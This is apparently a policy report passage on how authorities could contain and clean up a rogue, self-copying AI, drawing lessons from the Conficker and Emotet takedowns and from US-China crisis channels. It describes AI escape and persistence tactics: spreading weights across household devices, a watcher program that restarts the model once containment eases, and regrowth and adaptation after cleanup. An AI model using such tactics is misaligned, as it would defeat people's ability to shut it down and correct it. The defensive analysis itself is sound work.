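Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat lets the threat return. In his example, a rogue AI splits its weights among household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the program finds reports that the authorities are relaxing their measures, it restarts the model. This scenario is speculative, and a model spread across such devices would run very slowly. But defenders have long experience with the underlying problem of cleaning up infected machines that belong to other people.

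The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had fixed the Windows flaw it exploited. Estimates of its peak range from several million computers to about 15 million. Every day, each infected computer tried to contact a new list of domain names, in case the worm's creators had registered one and left instructions there.

Microsoft, security companies, researchers and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, formed the Conficker Working Group. The group calculated in advance the domain names that the worm would generate to look for updates, and registered or blocked them. The worm's creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 national domains, so the group had to recruit registries all over the world. The new version could also pass updates directly from one infected computer to another.

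The Conficker Working Group largely kept the worm's creators from using the network, but it couldn't clean the infected computers. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, a 2015 study by Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later and that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference.

Emotet was malware that spread mainly through email and let its operators give other criminals access to infected computers. In January 2021, authorities from the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, Britain, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine took control of several hundred of its servers. Europol and Eurojust, the European Union's agencies for police and judicial cooperation, coordinated the operation. The US Justice Department estimated that Emotet infected more than 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021.

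The police then used Emotet's own update system to distribute a file that uninstalled it on 25 April. The file did not remove other malware that Emotet had installed. The network was down for about ten months, until criminals rebuilt it in November using computers infected with a different program, TrickBot. By March 2022, Black Lotus Labs had counted about 130,000 infected machines.

### Where the comparison with malware fails

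Both campaigns succeeded by taking over the channel through which criminals gave orders. An infected computer that received no orders did comparatively little harm, so the working group could tolerate a million such computers. A model that runs its own inference can choose its next action without outside instructions. It also may not accept updates from anyone, in which case the police could not send it an uninstaller.

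Removing the same share of copies could have very different results for a worm and a self-copying AI model. If the Conficker worm peaked at 10 million machines, defenders and owners had removed about 90% of the infections after six years. If the AI model doubled every three days, the 10% left after a similar cleanup could grow back to the original number in about ten days. An AI system might also change its methods when defenders block it, whereas people had to write each new version of Conficker. Arresting a gang can end its criminal operation, but anyone who holds a model's weights can restart the model.

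In other respects a model is easier to fight. Conficker's file was well under a megabyte and ran on any unpatched Windows computer. Even a small model of 9 gigabytes is at least 9,000 times larger. The servers that a leading model needs belong mostly to companies with technical staff, who are easier to contact than millions of households. A model could also spread much more slowly than the Slammer worm of 2003, whose infections doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, too fast for any human response.

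The comparison works best for agents that use one developer's hosted model, because they depend on the developer's servers as Emotet depended on its own. It applies least well to small models running on neglected household devices. Defenders would find these as hard to clean up as Conficker, and would have no command channel to take over.

### Restoring service

Once investigators believe they have removed the threat, operators still have to decide which machines to trust. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a restricted "safe mode" while staff check them. The surest method is to leave the affected networks disconnected or replace the equipment, but he doubts anyone would do this unless the damage had been close to existential.

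If a hospital restores a backup made after an agent got in, it may also restore the agent's programs and stolen accounts. Staff need a backup from before the intrusion, so they have to know when it began. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. A victim told that late might have to choose between a backup nearly three months old and a newer one it couldn't fully trust. If it kept separate records of transactions, it could restore the older backup and add the missing data.

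### Cooperation across borders

Emotet's removal shows that police can act together when the countries involved already cooperate. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime requires its members to run a 24-hour contact point so that investigators can quickly ask one another to preserve evidence. About 80 countries have joined, but China hasn't. The convention supports criminal investigations, and it gives nobody the power to order a shutdown in another country.

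Chatham House, a British research institute, suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI. It also suggests that the United Nations' digital technology office could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents. An institution could activate such protocols without first negotiating a treaty, but both ideas are still proposals.

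Players in every run of the RAND exercise wanted a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI. In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to create something similar. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which announce a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House statement refers to "SI", while the Chinese statement refers to "AI".

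There is little sign yet that the US or China could use the channel in an emergency. In early November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing it, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who wanted to know whether the text defined an incident and who would staff each end of the channel. After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this.

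By comparison, the 1963 agreement that created the Washington–Moscow hotline specified the cable route, the backup radio link and the equipment at each end, and the line was working ten weeks later. But a working line doesn't help if one side refuses to answer, as happened in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

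The channel would be most valuable in the situation that divided the RAND players, when an attack could be the work of either a government or an uncontrolled AI system. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, points out that it is unclear how either country would convince the other that an intrusion by its agents wasn't deliberate. Because a government behind a deliberate attack would also deny it, a credible warning would have to include evidence that the other side could check for itself, such as the addresses of infected machines, copies of the agents' files and the developer's logs. Governments may be reluctant to share this evidence, because it could reveal how they monitor networks or expose an American company's model to a Chinese competitor. The channel also depends on developers finding incidents and reporting them to governments much faster than they did in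 2026.
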